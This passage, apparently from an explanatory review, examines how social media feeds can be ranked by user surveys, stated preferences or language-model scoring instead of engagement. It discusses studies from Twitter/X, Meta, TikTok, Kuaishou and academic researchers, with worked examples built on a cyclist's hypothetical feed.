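Readers judged that 62% of the political tweets Twitter picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the newest-first timeline. GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results when the researchers had it label the tweets.

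The last two rows matter most for choosing a ranking objective. Twitter's ranking was only slightly better than newest-first at picking tweets that people wanted, though it greatly increased the time they spent on the site. Engagement therefore carried some information about their preferences, but with political tweets the ranking did worse than newest-first.

Milli and colleagues then rebuilt each person's timeline from their answers. They scored every tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. The rebuilt timeline had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, and more happiness.

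However, nearly all of the political improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The rebuilt timeline contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Twitter's engagement timeline had shown people somewhat more of the other side than the newest-first timeline did (16% of political tweets against 11%). The rebuilt timeline did not detectably improve how readers felt about either side compared with the engagement timeline.

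People may prefer their own political side even on reflection, which could explain why ranking by stated preference tilted feeds toward that side. By contrast, an earlier study of Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group when the groups were racial or religious. The political tilt could also be due to the limited choice of tweets. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty per person, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When they broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell a lot and the tilt toward the reader's own side didn't grow.

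The analysis of the rebuilt timeline was exploratory, and it had the advantage of using people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is tiring.

X's ranking has changed a great deal since then, so the effect sizes above describe a feed that no longer exists. In April 2023 it used predictions of ten types of engagement, fewer than the current system does. The audit by Epstein and colleagues, which found that the algorithm promoted posts at odds with users' stated values, used feeds from September and October 2024. On average, users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted from those accounts. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23)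 than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values, while the posts that Democrats replied to conflicted slightly with theirs, and X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People who argue with posts they strongly dislike would then see more of them. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. The feeds they studied also predate the code X has published this year. Still, two audits about twenty months apart, using different measures, found that the ranking conflicted with what many users say they want or value.

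### Curating a feed for someone else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked people a question that encouraged more thought. They first showed young Americans a mock feed of eight posts for one minute and recorded what they engaged with. They then showed the same people eight other posts of the same kinds and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to what they would want in an ideal feed. People engaged with reliable and unreliable sources about equally, but gave significantly more coins to the reliable ones.

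The researchers interviewed only people with a gap, meaning they had engaged with a kind of low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. This definition is loose, since an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins. The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24, and the study can't show how common such gaps are.

In the interview, each participant picked one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a news feed for that person out of 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers then compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by total engagement. The participants' feeds were less similar to the engagement feed than randomly shuffled feeds were. Ignoring whatever drives engagement would have made their feeds about as similar to it as the random ones, so participants were, on average, giving lower positions to the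 posts with more engagement. The engagement feed was crude, though, with no personalization.

The curated feeds, unlike the timelines that Milli and colleagues rebuilt, kept about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not produce echo chambers. But the results could just as easily differ because the studies asked different questions. Milli's participants said what they themselves wanted to see, while Kim's said what an invented person ought to see, choosing from a set of posts that the researchers had deliberately balanced. One participant worried that without a mix of views, the invented person would get stuck believing that their own side could do no wrong. People may well want more balance in other people's feeds than in their own, but neither study tested for that.

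Four of the twenty built something close to an engagement feed. Two had a social media company's interests in mind, and one of them said the goal was to keep people on the site for as long as possible. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Those two had good values but lacked the facts to apply them, which longer reflection wouldn't have supplied.

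### Do surveys bring people back?

Companies will adopt surveys more readily if surveys help with retention. At the workshop, several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other models didn't, and the result depended on the question's wording and how the company measured retention. Cunningham and colleagues say they know of no clear public evidence on the point. Milli and colleagues later summarized the workshop as agreeing that surveys in ranking can improve retention. That goes further than the reports do, because a correlation doesn't show that adding the survey prediction to the ranking improved retention.

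Bakhshi and colleagues report that using a model to predict answers to their question about coming back raised retention in a 14-day test at Meta. Two weeks is short, given that early results at both YouTube and Facebook reversed over months. The question was also chosen because it predicts return visits, which makes it the most likely to increase them, so we can infer little from this test about whether "worth your time" would do the same. The best public figure for "worth your time" is about quality. When Facebook added predicted answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days.

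Most of the platforms at the workshop used surveys about single posts, yet the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls surveys "far from pervasive" as ranking signals. These can both be true because the workshop brought together people already working on alternatives to engagement, and the institute found that many companies use surveys to gauge general sentiment but not for ranking.

### How far to trust an answer

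A survey answer, like a tap on "not interested", doesn't include the user's reason. If the cyclist says that the bus notice wasn't worth their time, the platform should move it down for everybody if it was out of date, but only for the cyclist if they had already seen it at the stop.

One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. YouTube has asked people which good qualities a video had, and Kim's participants explained their choices aloud. One of them hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up ill feeling between the parties, a conflict that a rating would not have shown. Longer interviews have problems too. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved the preferences an interview had elicited but still didn't prefer the feeds built from them.

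An answer can still pass the counterfactual test without its reason if it changes when the reason does, but whether it changes depends on what the user knows. A cyclist who has heard that the stop is staying will say that the old notice wasn't worth reading, while one who hasn't heard will wrongly say that it was. Asking later would help, because by Monday evening the cyclist would know about the bus. The dating app Hinge, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute cites as a good example, asks people how their dates went, when they are able to judge.

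Meta's researchers surveyed users right after a video because people forget, and they wanted the emotional response to still be fresh. But on the Kleinberg model, a survey is meant to capture users' reflective preferences, and someone interrupted halfway down a feed may answer impulsively. Although moods unrelated to the post should roughly cancel out over thousands of answers, moods caused by the post won't, because everyone who sees an infuriating post answers while infuriated. None of these studies measured how much mood changes the answers, so it's hard to say how serious this problem is.

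The other common worry is that people give survey answers that sound good instead of saying what they really think. This is partly why economists have tended to trust behaviour over surveys. But some evidence points the other way. Milli's participants asked for more political content from their own side, which is not an answer that would make them look high-minded. When platforms asked users about sensitive content, users often said they liked it. And if people overrate every post equally, the ranking stays the same.

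Inflated ratings do harm when users inflate them more for worthy posts than for fun ones. Kim's participants may have had this bias, since eleven mentioned accuracy as a value for the ideal feed and only five mentioned entertainment. Asking what "people" would think is one way to avoid the problem, but the answers then describe other people's reasons instead of the user's own. Giving users a limited number of coins, such as ten, to divide among posts seems better, because a coin given to a fact-check can't also go to a cat video. The limit also avoids the problem of users giving almost every post a 4 or 5.

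## Turning a few survey answers into a ranking for everyone

Surveys inside a feed collect very few answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those surveys, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, the notice about the cyclist's bus stop, which matters to a few hundred passengers, would almost certainly get no survey answers.

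Platforms therefore have to predict nearly all the answers. They sample some views, correct for who responds, simplify the answers, train a model and add its prediction to the ranking score. Each step affects what the final number means.

### Who gets asked and who answers

Likes and reports come mostly from a small, active minority, and organized groups can fake them. A survey avoids much of this because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. But platforms differ in which video views they sample. In the surveys that Bakhshi and colleagues ran at Meta, the question could follow any recommended video, including one the user had skipped. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video. This ensures people have seen what they are judging, but the model gets no survey answers about videos that people rejected at once.

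Even with random sampling, some people answer surveys far more often than others. The usual correction weights each answer by the inverse of the person's probability of responding. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Forty heavy users answer, and 30 of them say the video was worth their time. Only ten light users answer, and three say yes. The raw share of yes answers is 33 of 50, or 66%. Heavy users had a 4% chance of responding and light users a 1% chance, so each heavy user's answer gets a weight of 25 and each light user's a weight of 100. The weighted share is 52.5%. This is what the platform would have found if everyone had answered, provided that the users in each group who didn't answer resemble those who did.

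Bakhshi and colleagues weighted survey answers by users' demographics, how active they were and how long they had been on the platform. None of these describes the video, so the weights can't correct for people who answer mainly when a video has annoyed them. TikTok's method can correct for some of this, because Yu, Wen and colleagues (*USM*, 2024) trained a second model to predict whether a given user would answer a survey about a given video, partly from how often that user had answered before.

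They measured the benefit with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Weighting raised the AUC for TikTok's satisfaction survey from 0.742 to 0.766, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to respond. The test could only include people who responded, even in that quarter.

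### Five answers become two

Meta's models predict yes or no instead of a rating from 1 to 5. For their question about coming back to the platform, Bakhshi and colleagues counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as no. They discarded the neutral answers because including them lowered the AUC by 2.3%.

Counting every positive survey answer as a yes makes the model easier to train, but the model can no longer distinguish a mild yes from an emphatic one. If a platform treated "worth your time" answers this way, a pleasant video that nine in ten people found mostly worth their time would get a higher prediction than a safety recall notice that six in ten found completely worth their time.

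Discarding the neutral answers also inflates the predictions. Suppose 100 people see a video: 32 would say they were likely to come back for more, 8 would say they were unlikely to, and 60 would give a neutral answer. A model trained without the neutral answers learns that the probability of a "likely" answer is 32/40, or 0.80, when it is 0.32 across the whole audience.

TikTok's model instead predicts whether someone will choose "I don't like it" and groups every other answer together, so a neutral answer counts the same as a favourable one. That suits a system meant to limit bad experiences, but it doesn't help rank an excellent video above a tolerable one.

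### Meta's User True Interest Survey model

In January 2026 Meta described a model of this kind for Facebook Reels, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model. Every day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta weights the answers to correct for nonresponse, groups them into two classes and trains a small model on them.

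This small model, UTIS, takes as inputs the main ranking model's predictions of how the user will react to each video, along with new features describing the user's behaviour, the content and signs of the user's interests. The design suits scarce survey answers, because a few thousand a day can train a small model to combine existing predictions much more easily than they could train a large network from scratch. UTIS outputs the probability that the video matches the user's interests. The final ranking formula includes this probability among its inputs, modestly boosting the video if it is high and demoting the video if it is low. Meta also uses UTIS earlier in the process to find candidate videos.

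Meta compared UTIS with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests. In the table, precision is the share of flagged videos that users agreed matched their interests, and recall is the share of all matching videos that the method flagged.

| | Earlier rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Both columns imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos counted as matches. Labelling every video a mismatch would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. UTIS is clearly better than that, but still makes many mistakes. Out of 1,000 videos, it would flag about 411 as matches, be wrong about 151 of them, and miss 133 actual matches.

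In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention improved too, but doesn't say by how much, or how long the test ran.

Prediction seems hard elsewhere too. One platform told the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. A weak predictor can still improve a feed, because single answers are noisy and the ranker makes many choices. But several platforms said that the same model performed differently on different kinds of content, such as cats and politics. Good average performance could therefore hide poor performance on the posts that matter most.

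### A question that predicts return visits

Bakhshi and colleagues use the name Retentive Relevance for their question about coming back. They tested whether a single answer to it helped predict if the person would watch videos again the next day, and did the same for "worth your time" and the question about interests that UTIS also uses. The baseline model already had 28 days of the person's engagement history, their activity that day, what they did with the video, its topic and some demographic information. The table gives the AUC with and without each survey answer.

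| Information used | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Baseline + likely to return | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Baseline + matches interests | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| Baseline + worth your time | 0.828 | 0.632 |

Only the question about returning produced a statistically significant gain, and it also raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. That is a large increase from one answer about one video, but the question almost asks people to forecast the same outcome the model predicts.

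The test also compares users with one another, whereas a ranker has to compare videos for the same user. Someone who opens the app every morning might answer "very likely" after any video. The engagement history in the baseline should account for some of that habit, but the gain was largest among people with little history, where the baseline can account for it least. A better test would compare several answers from each user. At TikTok, Yu and colleagues found that surveys were too sparse for this, so they checked how well their model ranked videos for individual users against reports, dislikes, likes and shares, even though the model was meant to correct for the limits of such behaviour.

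Meta's results weaken the case for choosing a survey question because it predicts return visits. The question about interests didn't significantly improve the forecast, yet Meta says that using it in UTIS improved retention. A ranking built on survey answers can bring more people back even if an answer doesn't predict whether a particular person will return.

### Three videos through the formula

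Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the answer about returning. They then adjusted the existing ranking score as follows, where p is the predicted probability of a yes:

final score = base score + boost + demotion

boost = α if p > 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = −β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, otherwise 0

The constants α and β set the strength of the adjustments. Bakhshi and colleagues say only that α is positive and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.10, β is 0.5, and three videos have predicted answers of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. The base scores in this example are also invented.

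| Predicted answer (p) | Base score | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.20 | 1.12 | −0.5 × 0.18 = −0.09 | 1.03 |

The adjustments reverse the order of the three videos, moving the first to last. But if that video's base score had been 1.25, its adjusted score would have been 1.16 and it would have stayed first. The survey prediction changes the order only when the existing ranker scores videos about equally.

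The thresholds reflect how far the engineers trust the model. Above 0.76, about 80% of its yes predictions are right. Below 0.38, they aimed for only 60% of its no predictions to be right, so about four in ten demoted videos could be ones the user would have welcomed. The demotion grows gradually as the score falls, so a video at 0.37 loses only 0.005, which limits the damage from mistakes near the threshold. Every video above 0.76 gets the same boost, so one at 0.77 gets as much as one at 0.99, while one at 0.75 gets none.

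Adding a term to the score is not the only way to use survey answers. Li and colleagues trained Kuaishou's ranker on them directly. Since the behavioural data would otherwise drown out the answers, they gave the answers a separate set of parameters, which training on behaviour can't overwrite. They then trained the whole system to minimize a sum of three losses, or measures of error:

total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

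The behaviour loss trains the main ranker in the usual way, and the survey loss trains a smaller network to rank videos that users called satisfying above the others. The alignment loss, adapted from a method for training language models on human preferences, pushes the main ranker towards the same ordering. Only the main ranker runs when someone opens the app. Removing the separate parameters hurt performance more than removing any other part, which supports the worry that behaviour data would drown out the survey answers. A drawback is that the survey's influence is spread through the ranker's parameters, so an outsider reading the scoring formula wouldn't find a survey term or its weight.

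### What the trials found

Bakhshi and colleagues tested their formula for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026) and the rate of likes by 0.169%, while skips fell by 0.188%. The prevalence of reported content fell by 1.36%, negative feedback by 1.527% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6% (±1.3).

The published paper gives its results as percentage changes in the table's column heading, but as percentage points in the caption and the text. Sessions per user is a count, so a change in it can't be in percentage points, and percentages are the more plausible reading throughout. If so, the trial produced about one additional session for every 3,300.

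An earlier preprint presented the method as a way to sustain long-term retention. Bakhshi and colleagues are more careful in the published version, where they say that next-day predictions and a two-week trial don't establish effects on longer-term value to users.

Other companies report a similar pattern. After TikTok launched its survey model, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. One set of improvements to the model's architecture raised long-term retention by 0.01%. In a seven-day test in two parts of Kuaishou's service, the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, watch time rose by about half a percent, and the retention measure rose by about 0.04%. At all three companies, complaints fell by much larger percentages than visits rose, though large percentage changes are easier to achieve for complaints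 because they are rare.

### Does this bring the old goal back?

A sceptic can argue that a survey prediction is engagement ranking under another name. Suppose a platform trains a logistic regression whose only inputs are its existing predictions of likes, replies and so on. The model then has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ (weight × P(action))

The left side rises whenever p rises, so sorting posts by the predicted survey answer gives the same order as sorting them by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. The weights now come from survey answers instead of engineers' judgement, and they may well be better for it. But the bus notice still can't rank above the friend's photos unless the model learns a negative weight for likes or replies.

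Both of Meta's models have other inputs, including information about the content, so they can do better than this. Neither account separates the contribution of those inputs from that of the engagement predictions. Bakhshi and colleagues show that people's answers about returning share little information with any of the engagement signals tested. But that result is about real answers, and the ranker uses predicted ones, which can't contain more information about someone's answer than the inputs they come from.

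The choice of question adds to the problem. A company that tests several questions and keeps the one that best predicts return visits is still predicting return visits, only through a survey, so even perfect predictions of the answers wouldn't move the bus notice up the ranking.

A reasonable defence of asking users about returning is that, in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A question about coming back is therefore closer to what people want on reflection than watch time is. But in that model, the reflective self returns whenever a session is worth more than the alternative, however small the difference, so the session worth 5 to the user and the padded one worth 1 both bring them back. Return visits can reveal a feed that drives people away, but they are a poor way to distinguish an acceptable feed from an excellent one.

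The trial results are better evidence in favour of the survey models. Low ratings, reports and "not interested" taps fell, which there would be little reason to expect if the models only restored the old goal of engagement. The ratings are weaker evidence, because UTIS was trained to predict those same ratings. Reports and "not interested" taps are more independent, but not completely, because the Retentive Relevance model takes signs of negative feedback as inputs and may partly have learned to demote whatever people are likely to complain about.

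Facebook has done that more directly. In a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it added a prediction of dislikes to the ranking, based on signals such as tapping the X in the corner of a post. Answers to "worth your time" improved by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%. A fair trial of a survey model would therefore compare it with a ranker that only gives more weight to negative feedback. Meta doesn't report such a comparison in either of its accounts, so although users benefit from seeing fewer videos they object to, it's unclear how much of that improvement is due to the survey.

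Researchers also disagree in practice about whether survey answers should be checked against behaviour or the reverse. Li and colleagues defend Kuaishou's survey by showing that people who call a video satisfying also engage with it more than usual. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses the same survey data but treats the answers as close to the truth and the behavioural signals as biased. Yu and colleagues mention random answers as a problem they have yet to solve, and agreement with behaviour is some evidence that people aren't answering at random. But a survey is most useful where it disagrees with behaviour, and a check for agreement can't show whether the answers there are right.

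### Applying the counterfactual and origin tests

Survey models have trouble with the bus notice on the counterfactual test. When the bus company drops its plan, the old notice keeps its topic, author and predicted likes. A model with the kinds of inputs that Meta describes would make the same prediction as before, because none of those inputs would show that the notice was out of date. New survey answers could eventually correct the ranking of a post with millions of views, but the notice will never get enough answers for that.

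The result is better for the cyclist who is sick of cat videos but can't stop watching them. The model may have learned from thousands of other people's answers that users who watch for a long time but repeatedly tap "not interested" usually answer no. It would then predict a lower answer for cat videos even if predicted watch time stayed high. Survey-trained ranking can pass the test when the reason follows a pattern that many users share, but it tends to fail when the reason depends on a fact about one post.

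Better inputs could narrow that gap. Meta says it is exploring large language models for this work, and a model that could read the notice and check it against current information might lower its prediction. Asking users for reasons would help too. When users say that a video is inappropriate, TikTok asks why on a second screen, and the model predicts each reason separately, so an engineer can treat "spammy" differently from "uninteresting". However, the options follow TikTok's safety rules, and those that Yu and colleagues list don't include "out of date".

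The origin test is about why a platform keeps a measure. Retentive Relevance does badly on it because its purpose was to predict return visits. The result for UTIS is less clear. Its question is about the user's interests, but Meta presents better retention as the mark of success for every deployed use of the model. The most informative cases are those in which using a survey measure reduces visits to the platform.

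*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described one such case that leaked. Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world". Demoting those posts made objectionable content less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good except for the drop in sessions, so the team tried a second version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions, and Facebook approved it. A company spokesman told the reporters that Facebook never changes its feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

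Facebook kept a version of the measure, but it appears to have decided how much weight to give users' judgements based on how the measure affected sessions. If other companies choose their survey models in the same way, the models that reach the public will mostly be those that didn't reduce visits. That could explain why the published trials at Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou all show users' ratings and retention improving together.

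## Ranking by named values or by the user's own instructions

Survey models had little chance with the cyclist's bus notice, because a platform would almost never ask anyone about it. A language model can read the notice as soon as the bus company posts it. A system can then rank posts by what they say, without waiting for reactions or survey answers to each one. This takes four steps:

1. Someone describes in words what the feed should contain more of or less of.
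2. A language model reads each candidate post and scores how well it fits the description.
3. The system multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up, sometimes together with predicted engagement.
4. The system sorts the posts by the total.

Such systems differ mainly in who writes the description. Researchers wrote it at first, but later systems let users choose from a list of values or type whatever they like.

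### Turning a political science scale into a score

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) observed that social scientists need definitions precise enough for different people to apply in the same way. A language model might be able to apply them too. The paper calls a ranking objective made from such a definition a "societal objective function".

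Jia and colleagues chose an existing measure of anti-democratic attitudes with eight parts, including animosity toward political opponents, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. They turned it into a set of rules, which people used to rate political posts. They then wrote a GPT-4 prompt for each part and added up the eight scores GPT-4 gave each post. These totals had a correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings.

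Researchers tested the scores on American partisans, using feeds of political posts that they had prepared. When they moved high-scoring posts down the feed, partisan animosity was 0.25 standard deviations lower than with an engagement-ranked feed. The effect was the same size in an experiment that used human ratings (1,380 participants) and one that used GPT-4's (558 participants). Participants didn't engage less or rate the experience as worse. Later live trials, including the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, also used language-model classifiers.

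However, the researchers alone decided which attitudes the feed should discourage, and a reader with a good reason to follow an angry argument about Congress couldn't tell the system so.

### Nineteen values with a weight for each

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose which values to rank by. The values come from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement, tradition and personal security. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

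GPT-4o receives a post's text, images and link descriptions, along with definitions of all 19 values and two examples that the researchers scored themselves. It returns a score from 0 to 6 for how strongly the post expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system computes:

score = Σ (weight × value score)

If two posts tie, they keep the order that X's own ranking gave them.

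Suppose the cyclist sets caring to 1, personal security to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the other sixteen values at 0. The value scores below are invented. The fork warning is a cycling club's post about the recall.

| Post | Caring | Personal security | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork warning | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Friend's photos | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bus notice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insult to cyclists | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

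This order is much better than the one engagement ranking produced. But the bus notice scores 0 because it expresses none of these values, so it ties with every other such post, and X's ranking determines their order.

The scale also gives a post the same score, 0, whether it contradicts a value or has nothing to do with it. If the cyclist had asked only for more tolerance, the insult and the bus notice would both have scored 0, and the insult would have stayed on top because X had put it there.

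### Could people recognize the values they had chosen?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues first tested whether people could notice the re-ranking. They had 141 Americans fill in a 57-item questionnaire that measures how much a person prioritizes each of Schwartz's values. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "For You" feed. In each of four rounds, participants saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed side by side, each twenty posts long. One was in X's order, and the other was ranked by a single value the participant had rated highly. Participants then judged which feed contained more content reflecting that value.

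People picked the right feed in 76.1% of rounds, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If they always chose correctly when they recognized the value and guessed otherwise, they recognized it in about 52% of rounds (2 × 0.761 − 1). They were correct 89.7% of the time for caring and 62.0% for freedom to determine one's own actions.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider picked the right feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. With the same correction for guessing, they recognized their settings in about 45% and 23% of rounds, respectively. Most people want more than one thing from a feed, so the results for multiple sliders are probably closer to ordinary use.

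These experiments measured recognition, not whether people preferred the new feed or thought it worth their time. Interviews with thirteen other people suggest that users often adjust a slider for something other than the value on its label. One person turned up achievement to get more posts about AI, and found it also brought up a motivational speaker they liked. Another cared about nature but turned that slider down because they felt people on Twitter amplify the worst of any discussion about it. A feed built from this person's questionnaire would have given them the opposite of what they wanted.

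### Letting users write instructions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type such explanations. Their method adds one term to the usual weighted sum:

score = engagement score + weight × predicted satisfaction given the request

Suppose the cyclist writes, "Show me anything that affects my ride to work." A model might predict how well each post satisfies this request, giving the bus notice 0.9, the friend's photos 0.1 and the insult, which mentions taxing cyclists off the road, 0.3. Multiplying these predictions by a weight of 2 and adding the engagement scores from the original example gives the notice 0.05 + 1.8 = 1.85, the insult 1.02 + 0.6 = 1.62 and the photos 0.60 + 0.2 = 0.80. The notice ranks first without anyone answering a survey.

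Asking a language model about every item for every request would cost too much, so Carroll and colleagues had a language model score 220,000 simulated examples and trained a smaller system to imitate it. The smaller system turns the request and each item into lists of numbers and compares them, so it can search a whole collection. By contrast, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues only re-ordered posts that X had already selected, which might not have included a bus notice with few likes.

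Carroll and colleagues tried this on films, with 19 users of the film-rating site Letterboxd. On a seven-point scale, the users rated how easily they could express their preferences at 6.2, compared with 3.2 when they had only genre and decade filters. They rated their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7, compared with 4.9. Film enthusiasts choosing something to watch are an easy case, though, because a good film doesn't go out of date when circumstances change.

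*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that Meta has tested on live traffic. A language model keeps a written profile of what each user has asked for and scores posts against it. The system filters out any post that scores below a threshold and ranks the rest by a mix of that score and predicted engagement. In a test in the US and Canada that lasted several months, users dismissed 1.70% fewer posts and disliked 2.74% fewer. Users in this test gave feedback by tapping options that the model wrote for each post, which named a sub-topic or style they might object to; they couldn't type their own requests. When Meta showed these options without changing the ranking, dismissals and dislikes didn't fall significantly, so the improvement seems to come from acting on the feedback.

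Xu and colleagues also checked whether the predictions of Meta's existing models already reflected what users had asked for. They compared the predicted chance that a user would tap "show less" on posts that matched the user's profile and on posts that didn't. The 90th percentile was 0.208 for matches and 0.199 for mismatches, so the prediction barely distinguished the two groups. This is better evidence than the survey trials gave that asking people adds information missing from a platform's predictions of behaviour.

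### How a sentence becomes a scoring rule

People often leave the things that matter most to them out of their instructions. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* presents a language-model interviewer designed to draw these out. It asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then what makes a post good or bad. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The model then writes a detailed specification. One prompt uses it to discard irrelevant posts, and another uses it to score the rest from 0 to 1.

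One participant first asked for "unbiased news" and "reliable, well-sourced stories", to avoid worrying about fakes. The table shows the rules that parts of this request became after the interview. The last column gives cases that each rule could get wrong.

| The user's wish | The scoring rule | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Lower the score for partisan takes, alarmist wording and calls to lobby politicians | A calm post that leaves out half the story |
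| Well-sourced | The best posts (0.8–1.0) link to a reputable source; one that only names its source gets 0.3–0.5 | A link that doesn't support the claim |
| Not fake | Score misinformation, and rumours presented as fact, at 0 | A false story that nobody has debunked yet |
| No place mentioned | Focus on the US, and lower the score of foreign news with no clear US relevance | A major event abroad |

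The user cared about whether stories were true, but most of the rule covers features that a model can see in a post, such as its tone, its length and whether it has a link. These are only proxies for truth, and a careful liar could produce all of them. The model is also instructed to reject misleading summaries, but the researchers describe no step in which the system opens a link or checks a claim. The rule also leaves out when a post was written, which is a serious gap for a news feed and would make the rule useless for bus notices.

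The focus on the US probably came from an answer in the interview. If so, the user agreed to it but may not have realized how much it would exclude.

### Whether the interview helped

In the main experiment, 400 people first typed a description of a feed with little guidance. About half of them then had the interview. The others wrote a second description by themselves, with written advice to consider the topics the interviewer asks about. Everyone then compared the feeds from their first and second descriptions.

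| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice only | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview improved more feeds than it worsened, while the written advice made little difference. People also approved of 56% of the posts in their interview feeds, compared with 50% in their first feeds.

It's harder to tell why the interview worked. The researchers credit the reflection it prompts, and interviewed people did become choosier, giving lower ratings even to posts from their first feed. But the interview also ended with a model writing a long, graded rule, whereas the people who got written advice had only their own text. In a fairer comparison, the model would have expanded that text into a rule as well. Participants also often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes copying and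 pasting them, so some of the preferences may have come from the model.

Nearly three in ten people preferred their first, rougher description. Some found the interview feed repetitive. One Star Wars fan got posts unrelated to Star Wars, perhaps because the extra conditions had diluted the one that mattered. The system also scored each post separately, so it couldn't follow a request for a balance between different kinds of post.

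### Whether people keep to what they asked for

An instruction is useful only while it describes what the person wants, and people forget to update it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried to solve this by asking people to reflect while they scroll. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets users name things they want to see more of or avoid. It occasionally asks whether the current video fits one of these preferences, and suggests new preferences when someone dislikes a video.

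YouTube's ranker learns from behaviour, so Compass turns the user's stated preferences into behaviour the ranker can learn from. When too few of the videos the user wants appear, it searches for some in a background tab, then watches and likes them. If that doesn't work, it inserts videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos that match something the user wants to avoid.

Fifteen people took part in a ten-day trial, with up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version in which they had to remember to update their preferences and re-align the feed themselves. In the Compass group, 49.3% of the videos matched something people had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3% in the other group. These videos took up 58.7% of watch time in the Compass group and 21.0% in the other. Both results compare two very small groups and don't measure change over time.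 The comparison group's feeds improved faster, from a much lower start, but were still behind at the end.

The videos that Compass users requested took up a larger share of their watch time than of their feed, which is evidence against the common suspicion that people ask for worthy things and then ignore them. But the requests were for things like Beatles history and the Champions League, which take little willpower to watch. The groups didn't differ significantly on content that people wanted to avoid, which is a harder test and the one that matters for the cyclist who reopens the freeloaders thread at midnight. Most preferences were also about topics, and few concerned habits such as compulsive use.

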